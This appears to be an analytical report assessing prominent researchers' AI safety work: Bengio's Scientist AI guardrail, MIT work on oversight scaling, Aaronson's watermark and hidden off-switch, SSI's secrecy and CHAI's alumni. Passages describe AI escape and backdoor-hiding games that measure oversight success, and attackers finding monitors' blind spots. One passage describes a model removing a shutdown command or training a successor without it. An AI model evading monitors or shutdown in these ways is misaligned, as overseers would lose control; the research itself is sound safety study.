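Critics also doubt that a system without goals can match one that runs its own experiments. Bengio replies that a good predictor can calculate how informative each possible experiment would be, and that the guardrail can reject the harmful ones. He expects Scientist AI to be more capable than ordinary models of the same size, because a system that models causes should perform better in unfamiliar situations. His past research gives some support for this, but he does not yet have results from a direct comparison.

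Bengio's answer on how much computing supervision needs is less consistent. Wiblin asked whether a larger agent might outwit the smaller Scientist AI watching it. Bengio said that a guardrail needs less computing because it specialises in predicting harm. Later in the interview, he criticised the small monitors that companies already use because a cleverer agent could find their loopholes. The Go experiments by Russell's colleagues support the second view, since an attacker that searched for blind spots beat a much stronger player. Scientist AI's guardrail would estimate its own uncertainty and could reject cases it didn't understand. That would help against some attacks, provided the estimate was reliable in the cases an attacker would look for.

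A harder problem is that companies may build systems beyond human control before LawZero has anything to offer. Bengio plans to have something useful at every stage, starting with a rough guardrail that lacks the full guarantee but might give LawZero time to finish the rest. He admits that this may not be enough. He thinks even a 1% chance that everyone dies is unacceptable, so people should try any promising method.

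Wiblin pointed out that the same concern could lead someone to work on ordinary safety measures. If patching current systems cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, a perfect design that came afterwards could remove only the last 10 percentage points. Bengio answered that the two approaches are compatible, and that his would cost a fraction of what companies spend. That is a good reason for somebody to fund LawZero, but it doesn't settle how much of the limited money for safety research should go to one design.

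Companies want agents and are competing to build them. Bengio believes that they take risks because they know of no method that is both safe and competitive. He thinks most would adopt one if it existed, and that governments would find it easier to regulate. Wiblin asked why companies weren't already investing in Scientist AI if it might also be more capable. Bengio said that they were too absorbed in small improvements to their current methods, and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. The mathematics came out a few months later, in July 2026. That month Catherine Saine, LawZero's vice-president of development and operations, said she still hoped to form partnerships with AI companies such as Toronto's Cohere.

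## What came of the moves by Tegmark, Aaronson, Hinton and Sutskever?

Russell and Bengio founded research organisations, whereas Tegmark redirected his laboratory, Aaronson spent two years at OpenAI, Hinton resigned and Sutskever started a company. In these last four cases, the kind of move predicts fairly well whether outsiders get anything they can check. Tegmark's students need publications for their careers, while Sutskever's investors have put in billions of dollars without seeing any. The kind of move is a poorer guide to whether a result matters for catastrophic risk, and four cases are too few to establish a rule.

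### Maps inside language models

Tegmark's group at MIT studies what neural networks have learned and how they store it. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether a model trained only to predict text also learns something like a map.

They fed place names into Meta's Llama-2 models and recorded the activations at the end of each name. To predict each place's latitude and longitude, they fitted a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Other probes predicted dates. The table shows how well the probes did with the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, on names not used to fit them. A score (R²) of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

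| Names | Number | Probe predicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Location | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Location | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Location | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.75 |

More flexible probes did hardly any better, which suggests that the models store this information in a simple form. The New York score is low because most of the places are obscure.

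A probe could score fairly well even if the model represented only which country each place was in, because the probe could learn the centre of each country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries when fitting the probes. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than the place itself, so guessing would give 50%. Leaving out countries raised the error from 7% to 16%. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others but not in the right position, and Gurnee and Tegmark called this only weak evidence for a real map.

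A probe can also find information that the model never uses, so the pair looked for single neurons that tracked place or time, and found some. In the smallest model, they set one "time neuron" to different values while the model completed a sentence about when a famous song, film or book came out. This changed the predicted decade in all three cases.

The experiment could have failed, since an earlier study had found only limited geographical knowledge in much smaller models. The data and code are public. The experiment bears only indirectly on catastrophic risk, because geographical knowledge isn't what makes people fear a model. If researchers could read the information in a model directly from its activations, deception would be easier to detect, but the paper doesn't test whether the method can be used this way.

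Tegmark's share of the credit is also unclear. Wes Gurnee got his funding from Open Philanthropy and another MIT professor, Dimitris Bertsimas, and he had already published work on probes that year without Tegmark.

### Can weaker systems supervise stronger ones?

A later paper from the group addresses AI risk much more directly. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often weaker, trusted systems could control stronger ones, as many safety plans require. Tegmark was one of the four authors, all at MIT.

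They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an attacker. They rated each model in both roles using Elo, the rating system from chess. If the overseer's rating is O and the attacker's is A, then

probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below the attacker wins about 9% of the time. To measure models' general ability, the team used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. This let them estimate how skill in each role grows with general ability.

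Oversight can also work in stages, with a weak overseer checking a slightly stronger system, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose, as an invented example, that a game gives overseers a 400-point advantage over attackers of equal general ability, and that both roles improve at the same rate. An attacker 400 points more capable cancels that advantage, so the overseer wins half the time. With one intermediate system halfway between them, each stage succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three stages, the chance that all succeed falls to about 56%. If the game favours attackers instead, extra stages only make failure more likely.

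These are the team's estimates for supervising a system 400 points more capable, using the best number of stages:

| Game | What the overseer does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Finds the hidden culprit in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Looks for a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keeps an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

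Debate looks far better than the others, but a judge who guesses is right half the time, so 51.7% is little better than chance. More encouragingly, better judges became more accurate, while better debaters didn't become more misleading. In the code game, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did, but this was because stronger models were more likely to produce a faulty program that otherwise worked, not because they were better at hiding faults.

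This bears on Rob Wiblin's question to Bengio about whether a large agent could outwit the smaller system guarding it. The answer seems to depend on the task. Engels and colleagues suggest choosing forms of supervision that favour the overseer and in which greater ability helps the overseer more than the system it supervises.

The exact percentages are less reliable. The team instructed models to behave deceptively, and a model that had learned deception in training might be better at it. The team played only single stages and calculated the rest by assuming that the stages were independent. In Wargames, another language model decided what happened, so an AI that escaped in the game might not be able to escape on a real computer. In 12% of the games, that model introduced the same fictional scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate.

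Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games will eventually yield an estimate of the probability that people lose control of a powerful AI. They call this the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have estimated a chance of less than three in 100,000 that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. They point out that a small risk adds up if people have to take it repeatedly. With a 10% chance of failure each year, for example, the chance that people are still in control would fall below half in the seventh year.

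The paper is a substantive contribution to a problem that companies have to solve, although its numbers describe games. A US National Science Foundation institute for AI and fundamental physics funded it, so Tegmark's group could do this work without raising money for a new safety organisation. Tegmark says he would need proof before trusting a superintelligence, and the two papers don't provide it. One finds information inside a model and the other estimates how often supervision fails, but neither can guarantee how any real system will behave.

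### Aaronson's watermark

Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, studies what computers can and can't do efficiently. He was spending a year at OpenAI when Filan (2023) interviewed him, and he eventually stayed for two. OpenAI's alignment team had recruited him partly because his field has theorems showing how a weak but trustworthy checker can force a powerful, untrustworthy machine to give true answers. The theorems apply only to statements in precise mathematical form. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, an October 2025 talk, Aaronson asked how anyone could put "this AI will be nice" into that form, and suggested that doing so might be 90% of the problem.

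His best-known result at OpenAI was about something else, a way to mark text so that people can later tell that a language model wrote it. A model gives each possible next word a probability and normally draws one at random. (Models really work with pieces of words, but whole words are easier to follow.) Aaronson replaced the random draw with one that only looks random. A secret key gives each candidate word i a number r_i between 0 and 1, which changes with the preceding text. The system picks the word with the largest

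r_i^(1/p_i)

where p_i is the probability that the model gave the word.

Suppose the sentence so far is "The cat sat on the", and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.75 and "sofa" 0.25. The exponents are 4/3 for "mat" and 4 for "sofa". Raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so "sofa" needs a higher number from the key to be chosen. If the key gives "mat" 0.5 and "sofa" 0.7, the scores are 0.40 and 0.24, and the system writes "mat". If "sofa" gets 0.9 instead, its score is 0.66 and the system writes "sofa".

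The handicap is exactly the right size. "Mat" wins when

r_sofa^4 < r_mat^(4/3), or equivalently r_sofa < r_mat^(1/3)

Since r_sofa is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens with probability r_mat^(1/3). Averaging over every possible value of r_mat gives

∫₀¹ r^(1/3) dr = 3/4

which is the probability the model gave "mat" in the first place. For any other probability p, the exponent 1/3 becomes (1 − p)/p, and the integral comes to p. The watermark therefore leaves the average output unchanged, although the same key will always choose the same word at the same point in the same text.

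Anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers for each word in a document. They should average about 0.5 in text that a person wrote, but the average is higher in watermarked text because words with high numbers tend to win. In the example, the winning word's number averages 0.63. Over 100 choices like this one, ordinary text would have less than a 1% chance of averaging above 0.57, so the watermark would stand out. If the model is certain of the next word, that word wins whatever its number is, so it provides no evidence of a watermark.

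According to Fu (2024), in *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method*, Aaronson first presented his watermarking method in slides, without proofs. Others wrote out the proofs. Fu also notes that the method is essentially the Gumbel-max trick, an existing sampling technique, so the new part was using it with a secret key to mark text. Other researchers have since developed several related schemes. A 2025 course at UC San Diego taught Aaronson's method and had students adapt it to DNA sequences, which about half the groups did correctly. This is unusually good evidence that others have used a method its inventor hadn't formally published.

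OpenAI built a version of the watermark but never deployed it. According to Aaronson, the company worried, among other things, that customers would dislike the watermark and move to a competitor. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), he explained that the company also hesitated to offer the public a detector because an attacker could use it too. Google DeepMind uses a method that Aaronson calls extremely similar in its Gemini models, as part of a system called SynthID, but gives few people access to the detector. The similarity alone doesn't show that Google got the idea from him.

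A student can easily evade the watermark by asking for an essay in French and putting it through a translation program. Aaronson's colleagues in alignment have also told him that they want to stop a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, not stop students from cheating. He replies that the method raises a deeper question, whether anyone can mark an AI so that people can always recognise its work. A mark that doesn't survive translation is far from answering that question. The watermark easily passes the first three tests for a substantive result, but passes the fourth only weakly.

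### Aaronson's work since OpenAI

Aaronson has continued to work on alignment. He has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to build a group in Austin, and in late 2025 he was recruiting doctoral students and postdocs for the following autumn.

Aaronson has worked with John Dunbar, an undergraduate, on a conjecture by Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley. Christiano conjectures that when a neural network has a property that would be very unlikely by chance, the network contains short evidence of it that someone could check efficiently. One such property would be never giving an entirely negative answer to any of an astronomical number of inputs. If he is right, inspectors might be able to confirm, without trying every input, that a network will never do some forbidden thing. Aaronson is sceptical, because the network might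 have the property for a reason too complicated for anyone to understand.

He and Dunbar haven't settled the conjecture. They worked out which networks it makes sense for, since some random networks give nearly the same answer to every input and are no use as a comparison. Their theorem covers random networks that are exponentially wider than they are deep. In these, the answers to different inputs quickly become unrelated only if the function that each neuron applies averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU, a popular function that turns negative numbers into zero, fails because its average is about 0.4, but subtracting that average fixes it. This is a real theorem about a question that matters for safety, but so far it only helps people ask the question properly.

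Aaronson has also promoted a hidden off switch. UT Austin Machine Learning Laboratory's *2023 Machine Learning Laboratory Public Lecture with Scott Aaronson* (2023) listed such cryptographic "backdoors" among his proposals. Developers would train a model to shut down on a secret command, hidden so well that the model couldn't find it by examining its own weights. Unlike the off switch in Russell's game, this one wouldn't depend on the model being unsure what people want. Aaronson sees a large gap in the idea, because a model might get rid of the command without finding it. It could wrap itself in code that blocks anything resembling a shutdown, or train a successor without the command. He would like to define a backdoor that a model could remove only by damaging its own abilities, but hasn't yet done so.

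He said in the 2025 talk that after several years he still had no systematic answer to what theorists like him could do for alignment, only a collection of problems where theory had helped or might help.

### Hinton after Google

Hinton resigned so that he could speak about AI risk, and the main gift for his safety work since then funds more of that speaking. The University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (January 2026) announced US$700,000 from the Good Ventures foundation for his work as a "high-profile global ambassador for AI safety". Good Ventures also provides much of the money that Coefficient Giving distributes, so the same donors have now supported Russell, Bengio, Aaronson and Hinton.

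Hinton's base is the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute, where other people do safety research. Sheila McIlraith works on getting models to account for how their decisions affect others. Roger Grosse, who also works on Anthropic's alignment team, traces models' unexpected behaviour to the training data that caused it. Both professors have their own research programmes, and the institute dates from 2019, four years before Hinton left Google, so it would be wrong to credit him with their results.

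A much larger sum carries Hinton's name but has little to do with AI risk. Google, the company he left, announced C$10 million for a Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence in *We’re celebrating Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel-winning legacy with the University of Toronto*. The Logic reported that the university would match it. The chair is for "curiosity-driven, fundamental research", so its holder could equally work on safety or on making AI more capable. Google gave the money to honour work Hinton did long before he resigned.

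In June 2024 Hinton also backed CuspAI, a start-up that uses deep learning to design new materials and had just raised $30 million, according to Fortune (2024). This is consistent with his view that AI can do a lot of good, but it isn't safety research either.

Hinton was a co-author of *Managing AI Risks*, a position paper that reports no new experiment. Since his stated aim was to be heard, his resignation is better judged by its effect on the public, officials and other researchers than by his own papers.

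### Safe Superintelligence

In 2012 Hinton and two of his graduate students, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built AlexNet, a neural network for recognising objects in pictures that helped to start the current boom in AI. Sutskever later led OpenAI's Superalignment team, to which Aaronson belonged. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company says that its only product will be superintelligence and that the need to sell anything else won't distract it.

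Published totals for investment in SSI range from $7 billion to $8 billion. SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, Fortune (2025) reported, and another $2 billion in 2025 at more than six times that valuation, according to The Decoder. Gross, the chief executive, left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever took over. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a supply of its newest chips that would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. NVIDIA did not give the amount, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put it at about $5 billion. The three rounds add up to about $8 billion, more than 200 times the US$35 million that donors had given LawZero by August 2025, for a staff of about 50.

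As of 14 November 2026, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in 29 months, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026). Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, had said in August that a first model would arrive within days, but none did. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) gave an 8% chance that SSI would show anything before the end of the year.

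In December 2023, Sutskever and his colleagues on OpenAI's Superalignment team published experiments on whether a weak model could train a stronger one without holding it back, a problem close to the one Tegmark's group later studied. Their paper described the methods and where they fell short. Sutskever has published no comparable work since founding a company devoted entirely to safety.

SSI's researchers may have made important discoveries, but outsiders can't tell a discovery from a dead end. Without a stated claim, they can't say what result would prove the company wrong, and they can't repeat an experiment without data or code. They also don't know how many ideas have failed. If SSI eventually publishes one success, they won't know whether it was the first method tried or the hundredth, which affects how much confidence the result deserves.

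Investors' confidence in SSI is a poor substitute for published research. NVIDIA said that it had obtained "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research" before investing, so at least one knowledgeable outsider has seen some of it. But NVIDIA sells the chips that SSI needs, and Globes reported that SSI's purchases of processors would probably repay NVIDIA's investment. Even if NVIDIA is right that the research will produce a powerful model, it may know little about whether the model will be safe. Earlier investors had only limited insight into the research, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder.

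In August 2026 Globes described speculation that SSI had built a model that could keep learning by changing its own weights as it read. The experts it cited thought this might be the real breakthrough, but were not at all certain that the company had made a safer model. If the rumour is true, safety tests would be less reliable, because the model would keep changing after it was tested.

SSI has a reasonable case for some secrecy, since it intends to advance capabilities as fast as it can while keeping safety ahead, and a method that makes AI more capable could help less careful companies. That justifies withholding how to build a powerful model, but not every test of whether it deceives people or accepts correction. OpenAI and Anthropic also have commercial secrets, yet they publish some of their safety research. If SSI has found a better way to align AI, the companies now training the most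 capable models can't use it unless SSI shares it.

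## Where did the researchers they trained go?

A centre's paper count excludes the work its students do after they leave. Hadfield-Menell and Fernández Fisac, for example, both trained at Berkeley, but their recent papers count for MIT and Princeton. A centre that trained most of a field's researchers could therefore still look unproductive by its paper count.

LawZero is too young to have many former researchers, so CHAI is the better test. About half of the 17 former doctoral students it names clearly work on catastrophic risk. It is much harder to say how much of that is due to CHAI or Russell.

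### The students CHAI singled out

In his 2020 progress report, Russell named four people he thought were likely to contribute substantially to alignment and to safety on the scale of whole societies. All four went on to good posts, but they don't all work on the same problem.

Dorsa Sadigh finished her doctorate in 2017 and became a professor at Stanford, where she studies robots and self-driving cars that learn what people want. The report classed 33 of the 44 papers she had written since July 2016 as directly related to CHAI's goals. That count is generous, since one of the report's examples is about using self-driving cars to relieve traffic jams. Jaime Fernández Fisac spent a year at the self-driving car company Waymo before he moved to Princeton. Most of his work is on the safety of robots, though his 2026 paper deals directly with machines that accept correction.

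The other two are closer to Russell's original concern. CHAI (2020) announced that Dylan Hadfield-Menell would go to MIT and Rohin Shah to DeepMind. As far as CHAI knew, Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired as a professor after a job talk about the risks of misaligned AI. Shah now leads Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, according to *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.) *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the team as the main group at the company working directly on technical approaches to existential risk. No other former CHAI student on the list holds such a senior safety post at a frontier developer.

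The 2023 report is a fairer sample because Russell listed everyone he counted as finishing a doctorate that year. Adam Gleave went to FAR.AI, the safety organisation he had co-founded. Michael Dennis, who researches how to generate training environments automatically, went to DeepMind. Andrea Bajcsy, who had studied robots whose models of what people want are wrong, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Paria Rashidinejad stayed at Berkeley as a postdoc.

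### The rest of the list

CHAI's web page *Our People* lists nine more former doctoral students. The table covers these nine and the eight above, with each person judged by their job and research.

| Former student | Post | Works on catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | Professor, Stanford | Partly |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Professor, Princeton | Partly |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Professor, MIT | Yes |
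| Rohin Shah | Head of AGI safety and alignment, Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Adam Gleave | Founder, FAR.AI | Yes |
| Michael Dennis | Researcher, Google DeepMind | Unclear |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Professor, Carnegie Mellon (2023) | Partly |
| Paria Rashidinejad | Postdoc, Berkeley (2023) | Unclear |
| Dan Hendrycks | Director, Center for AI Safety | Yes |
| Lawrence Chan | Technical staff, METR | Yes |
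| Daniel Filan | Research manager, MATS | Yes |
| Vael Gates | Head of community, FAR.AI | Yes |
| Sam Toyer | Model safety team, OpenAI | Yes |
| Olivia Watkins | Technical staff, OpenAI | Unclear |
| Smitha Milli | Research scientist, Meta | No |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | Chief executive, Hortus AI | No |
| Thanard Kurutach | Research scientist, Cruise | No |

Shah and Fernández Fisac both published from their posts in July 2026. The source for most of the other jobs is CHAI's page, which is undated and partly stale. Hadfield-Menell's entry, for example, still says he will start at MIT in July 2021.

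Eight of the 17 clearly work on AI risk, and three more do so partly. Some of these judgments are debatable. Toyer's team may spend much of its time on everyday misuse, and Filan and Gates mostly help others do research. The three in the last rows chose other subjects. Milli studies the effects of social media algorithms, Gilbert studies the ethics and politics of machine learning, and Kurutach went to a company that makes self-driving cars.

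On the strict count, the four people Russell praised in 2020 were about as likely as the other 13 to get a clear yes (two of the four, against six of the 13). If part-time interest also counts, all four qualify, against seven of the 13.

Staff who were not doctoral students left for a similar mix of companies and universities. Alex Turner, a research fellow, joined an alignment team at Google DeepMind, and the postdoc Erdem Bıyık became a robotics professor at the University of Southern California. CHAI (2021) reported that one of its two departing research engineers was going to Google and the other to a master's course in Zurich.

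### Who is missing from the list

The 17 do not include everyone who started, so eight out of 17 is not a success rate. In September 2020 the centre had roughly 25 doctoral students, and more have joined since. The alumni page lists only 15 former students and omits Bajcsy. If, hypothetically, 30 students have left and the 13 missing from the count all went into unrelated work, the share with a clear yes would fall from 47% to 27%. People who drop out or change subject are probably the easiest for a centre to lose track of, so an incomplete list is likely to make its record look better than it is.

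Adding up the progress reports doesn't solve this. The three reports list four, six and four people as trained by the centre, a total of 14. But the six in Russell (2022), *CHAI Progress Report*, include Shah and Hadfield-Menell, whom he had already named in 2020, and Karthika Mohan, who went to Oregon State University after a CHAI postdoc but had earned her doctorate at UCLA. Removing the two repeats and Mohan leaves 11. None of the reports lists Hendrycks as a graduate, even though he left in 2022 and runs the organisation behind the best-known statement on extinction risk.

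### Dividing the credit for one student

Most of these students had more than one adviser. Shah's three advisers at CHAI were Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell. If each of them counts him as a researcher they trained, he is counted three times.

If the credit is divided equally, each adviser gets a third. But Shah spent only about half of his six-year doctorate at CHAI. He began in 2014 on programming languages with a different professor, joined CHAI in the autumn of 2017, and finished in 2020. If the credit is divided by time, the CHAI advisers share half of it and get a sixth each.

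Another method is to look at Shah's co-authors. Russell's 2020 report describes four papers that Shah wrote or co-wrote. Dragan and Abbeel both co-wrote three of them, and Russell co-wrote none.

| Rule | Russell | Dragan | Abbeel | Training before CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to every adviser | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Equal shares of the time at CHAI | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
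| Papers described in 2020 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Russell's share of the credit for Shah, his centre's most influential former student, can therefore range from all to none. The last row understates his share, because he later wrote papers with Shah, and an adviser can change a student's mind without co-writing a paper. Russell also founded the centre that Shah moved to. But Abbeel had been a Berkeley professor since 2008 and would have had students even without CHAI.

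### Students who were already interested

Some of these people would probably have worked on AI risk anyway. Shah was already convinced that safe AI was important when he joined CHAI, so the centre gave him a place to work but didn't prompt his interest. Filan spent part of 2016 working with researchers outside Berkeley on whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own goals.

All four of the people Russell praised in 2020 had started their doctorates by 2014. CHAI opened in August 2016, so it can't have attracted them to Berkeley, though it may have changed what they worked on.

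Fernández Fisac is the best example of someone Russell won over. He became interested in the centre's subject when he took a course on human-compatible AI that Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016. That counts more in favour of Russell as a teacher than of the centre, which didn't exist yet.

A better test would compare the careers of applicants CHAI narrowly rejected with those of the students it admitted. If both groups went into safety research at the same rate, the centre would have selected people already committed to the field without increasing the number who entered it, though it might still have made them better researchers.

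### Courses, a textbook and a workshop

CHAI also taught people who never joined it. Russell taught two more graduate courses, one in 2018 with Andrew Critch on controlling very capable AI and one in 2020 with two philosophers and an economist. CHAI says the courses helped interest several students in its work, including Milli, who later moved to a different kind of problem.

Russell reaches by far his largest audience through *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. In his 2020 report, he wrote that almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries used it. The fourth edition, published that year, explains the dangers of giving a machine a fixed objective and covers most of the technical material in CHAI's main papers. Few safety researchers have had such a direct way to reach ordinary computer science students.

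But most of the 1,500 universities must have adopted earlier editions, which they chose for the chapters on search, logic and learning. A lecturer can assign the book and skip the parts about risk. To find out whether the fourth edition changed anything, someone would have to compare students who used it with those who used the third, or ask how many courses assign the new material.

As a student at CHAI, Shah started the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of safety research that by 2020 had more than 1,700 subscribers and had summarised almost 1,500 papers. It was one of CHAI's most useful pieces of teaching, giving newcomers a way into research scattered across conferences and blogs.

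CHAI offers indirect evidence that it drew people into the field. It reports that the committee that admits students to Berkeley's AI laboratory noticed a growing number of applicants mentioning CHAI. This fits Open Philanthropy's hope that a centre would make careers in the field easier to start. The evidence is weak, because CHAI gives no figures and several committee members were themselves CHAI investigators. Applicants also tend to name whatever they think a department wants to hear about, and some would otherwise have studied the same subject elsewhere.

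The other piece of evidence is a survey of participants in CHAI's 2020 workshop, in which a little over half said the workshop had led them to make significant changes to their work. The report doesn't give the number of replies. If all 150 participants answered, that would be about 80 people, which is impressive for one online event. If only 60 answered, it would be a little over 30, or about a fifth of those who attended. Nobody checked later what the changes were or whether they lasted. Past participants had recommended most of the guests, so many guests already worked on safety, and for them a change could mean moving from one safety problem to another.

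### Training without a famous founder

MATS is a useful comparison because it trains safety researchers but isn't led by a famous scientist. Its training lasts a few months, compared with five years or more for a doctorate. Even so, MATS led more papers in the 2026 conference count than any other organisation, including CHAI.

A training programme can produce a great deal of safety research without a famous scientist like Russell or Bengio. But the count favoured training programmes and recent papers, so it doesn't show that these programmes train people better. A short programme can also share the credit for papers by people whom a university had already spent years training.

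CHAI and MATS are not wholly separate. Filan, whose doctoral supervisor was Russell, now helps to run research at MATS, so any newcomer he helps there benefits indirectly from CHAI's training. He is probably not the only link, since experienced mentors must themselves have been trained somewhere. Famous founders may therefore have mattered most when hardly anyone else could teach the subject, and less once their students could teach it too.

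A fair comparison of the two would have to include everyone who started at either one, what they were doing beforehand, and where they were several years later.

### Is a job at a frontier developer a success?

Four of the 17 work for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and CHAI's 2020 report described a post at DeepMind as "top-tier and influential". The usual argument for these jobs is that frontier developers build the systems that could be dangerous, so safety researchers can do the most good there.

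On 8 October 2026, Bengio published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, asking those who put safety first to leave the frontier developers. He said he was not judging those who stayed, and accepted that they had far more information and resources than outsiders. But he argued that their work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because safety could conflict with a company's main goal of shipping the next model. He wrote that the heads of the companies had often spoken about the danger but had still given safety research too low a priority.

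He also rejected the argument that each company must keep going because a rival, or China, would otherwise get there first. He thought no company and neither country was ready to build such systems safely. He wanted the researchers to join LawZero and similar groups.

If one accepts his view, the alumni table looks different, because two of the eight people with a clear yes, Shah and Toyer, work at frontier developers. Shah would go from being the centre's greatest success to being someone whom a fellow campaigner of its founder wants to resign.

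Bengio drew on the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and tried only to make their own part of it as safe as they could. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety, because none can risk falling behind. Benton was moving to METR, the independent evaluator where Chan works, so he could keep using what he knew without working for a company that builds the models.

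### The case for staying

Shah had given his own view in an interview with 80,000 Hours ten months before the letter. As Wiblin summarised it, Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely. He believes the harder problem now is getting safety measures adopted inside a company with many competing demands, rather than working out which measures to take. If he is right, the work needs people inside the companies. Bengio is much more worried about the danger and trusts the companies less, so the two could disagree about whether anyone should join a company's safety team even if they agreed about what the team does.

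Other defenders of staying argue that if the people most worried about AI resign, companies will probably replace them with people who worry less, and may become less willing to report accidents or support regulation. One reply is that this argument ignores what the same people could achieve outside the companies, as evaluators, campaigners or nonprofit researchers. Some critics go further and say that most company safety work helps to justify building ever larger models.

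The blogger Scott Alexander made the fullest case against mass resignations in an essay that autumn, although it wasn't a reply to Bengio. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes and then attacks the essay in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. SURA is Alexander's name for the advice to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause but doubts it will happen. He thinks that without one, much of humanity's chance depends on the companies that care most about alignment staying ahead, and that they can't do so if their most careful people have left.

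Mowshowitz calls this Alexander's strongest point and accepts that an extreme version of SURA could do harm. But he thinks a moderate number of resignations might help even if no pause comes, and that resigning in public clearly raises the alarm. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objects to the underlying plan. He says it amounts to the openly nationalistic case for racing, which is that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good people, and so we should build it first.

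Coxon's case partly supports both sides. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Coxon's warning differed from earlier ones because important people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed it. The resignation drew attention to the problem, but the endorsements carried extra weight because they came from people who had stayed.

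Staff can also put pressure on governments without resigning. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the statement asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible, not for the slowdown itself. Still, it had more force coming from current employees than it would have had from former ones.

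Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company halt its research on more capable models but keep the staff, moving them to alignment and products. It could resume training if no other company followed. This would avoid much of the damage Alexander fears, but only a company's leaders can order it, and Bengio was writing to employees.

They would also need jobs. LawZero hopes to add about 60 posts by mid-2027. Even if it filled them all with people who signed the July statement, many of whom don't work on safety, it could hire only about one in twenty of the signers.

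## Did frontier developers change their practice because of this work?

Former CHAI students work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but their jobs don't show that either company trains or tests its models differently. To show that, someone has to connect a particular idea to a particular practice. The evidence can have four strengths, from weak to strong:

1. Citation: a paper from the company cites the work.
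2. Attribution: an official company document names the work as a source. The documents that matter most are system cards, which report a new model's abilities and safety tests, and safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company tests for and its planned response.
3. Adoption: the company builds the method into how it trains or tests models.
4. Dependence: the company wouldn't have had the method otherwise.

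A citation alone is weak evidence that research changed a developer's practice. Adoption is much better evidence, though a company may adopt something it would soon have invented anyway. A company may also use an idea for years without naming the source, so a missing citation doesn't prove a lack of influence.

The verdicts below are not based on a count of attributions, but the lack of a count doesn't mean that the number is zero. A fair count would cover the recent system cards and safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It should count documents rather than mentions, because companies reuse text from one card to the next. It should also leave out tests of general ability. Dan Hendrycks, a former CHAI student, led the creation of MMLU, an exam-style test that companies have often used to advertise new models, but a high score doesn't mean that a company took up a safety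 idea.

### Where training on human preferences came from

The biggest change CHAI might have caused is training on human preferences, the method that taught chatbots to follow instructions. It resembles an assistance game because the machine has to infer what people want from their choices. But the method came mainly from other groups' work.

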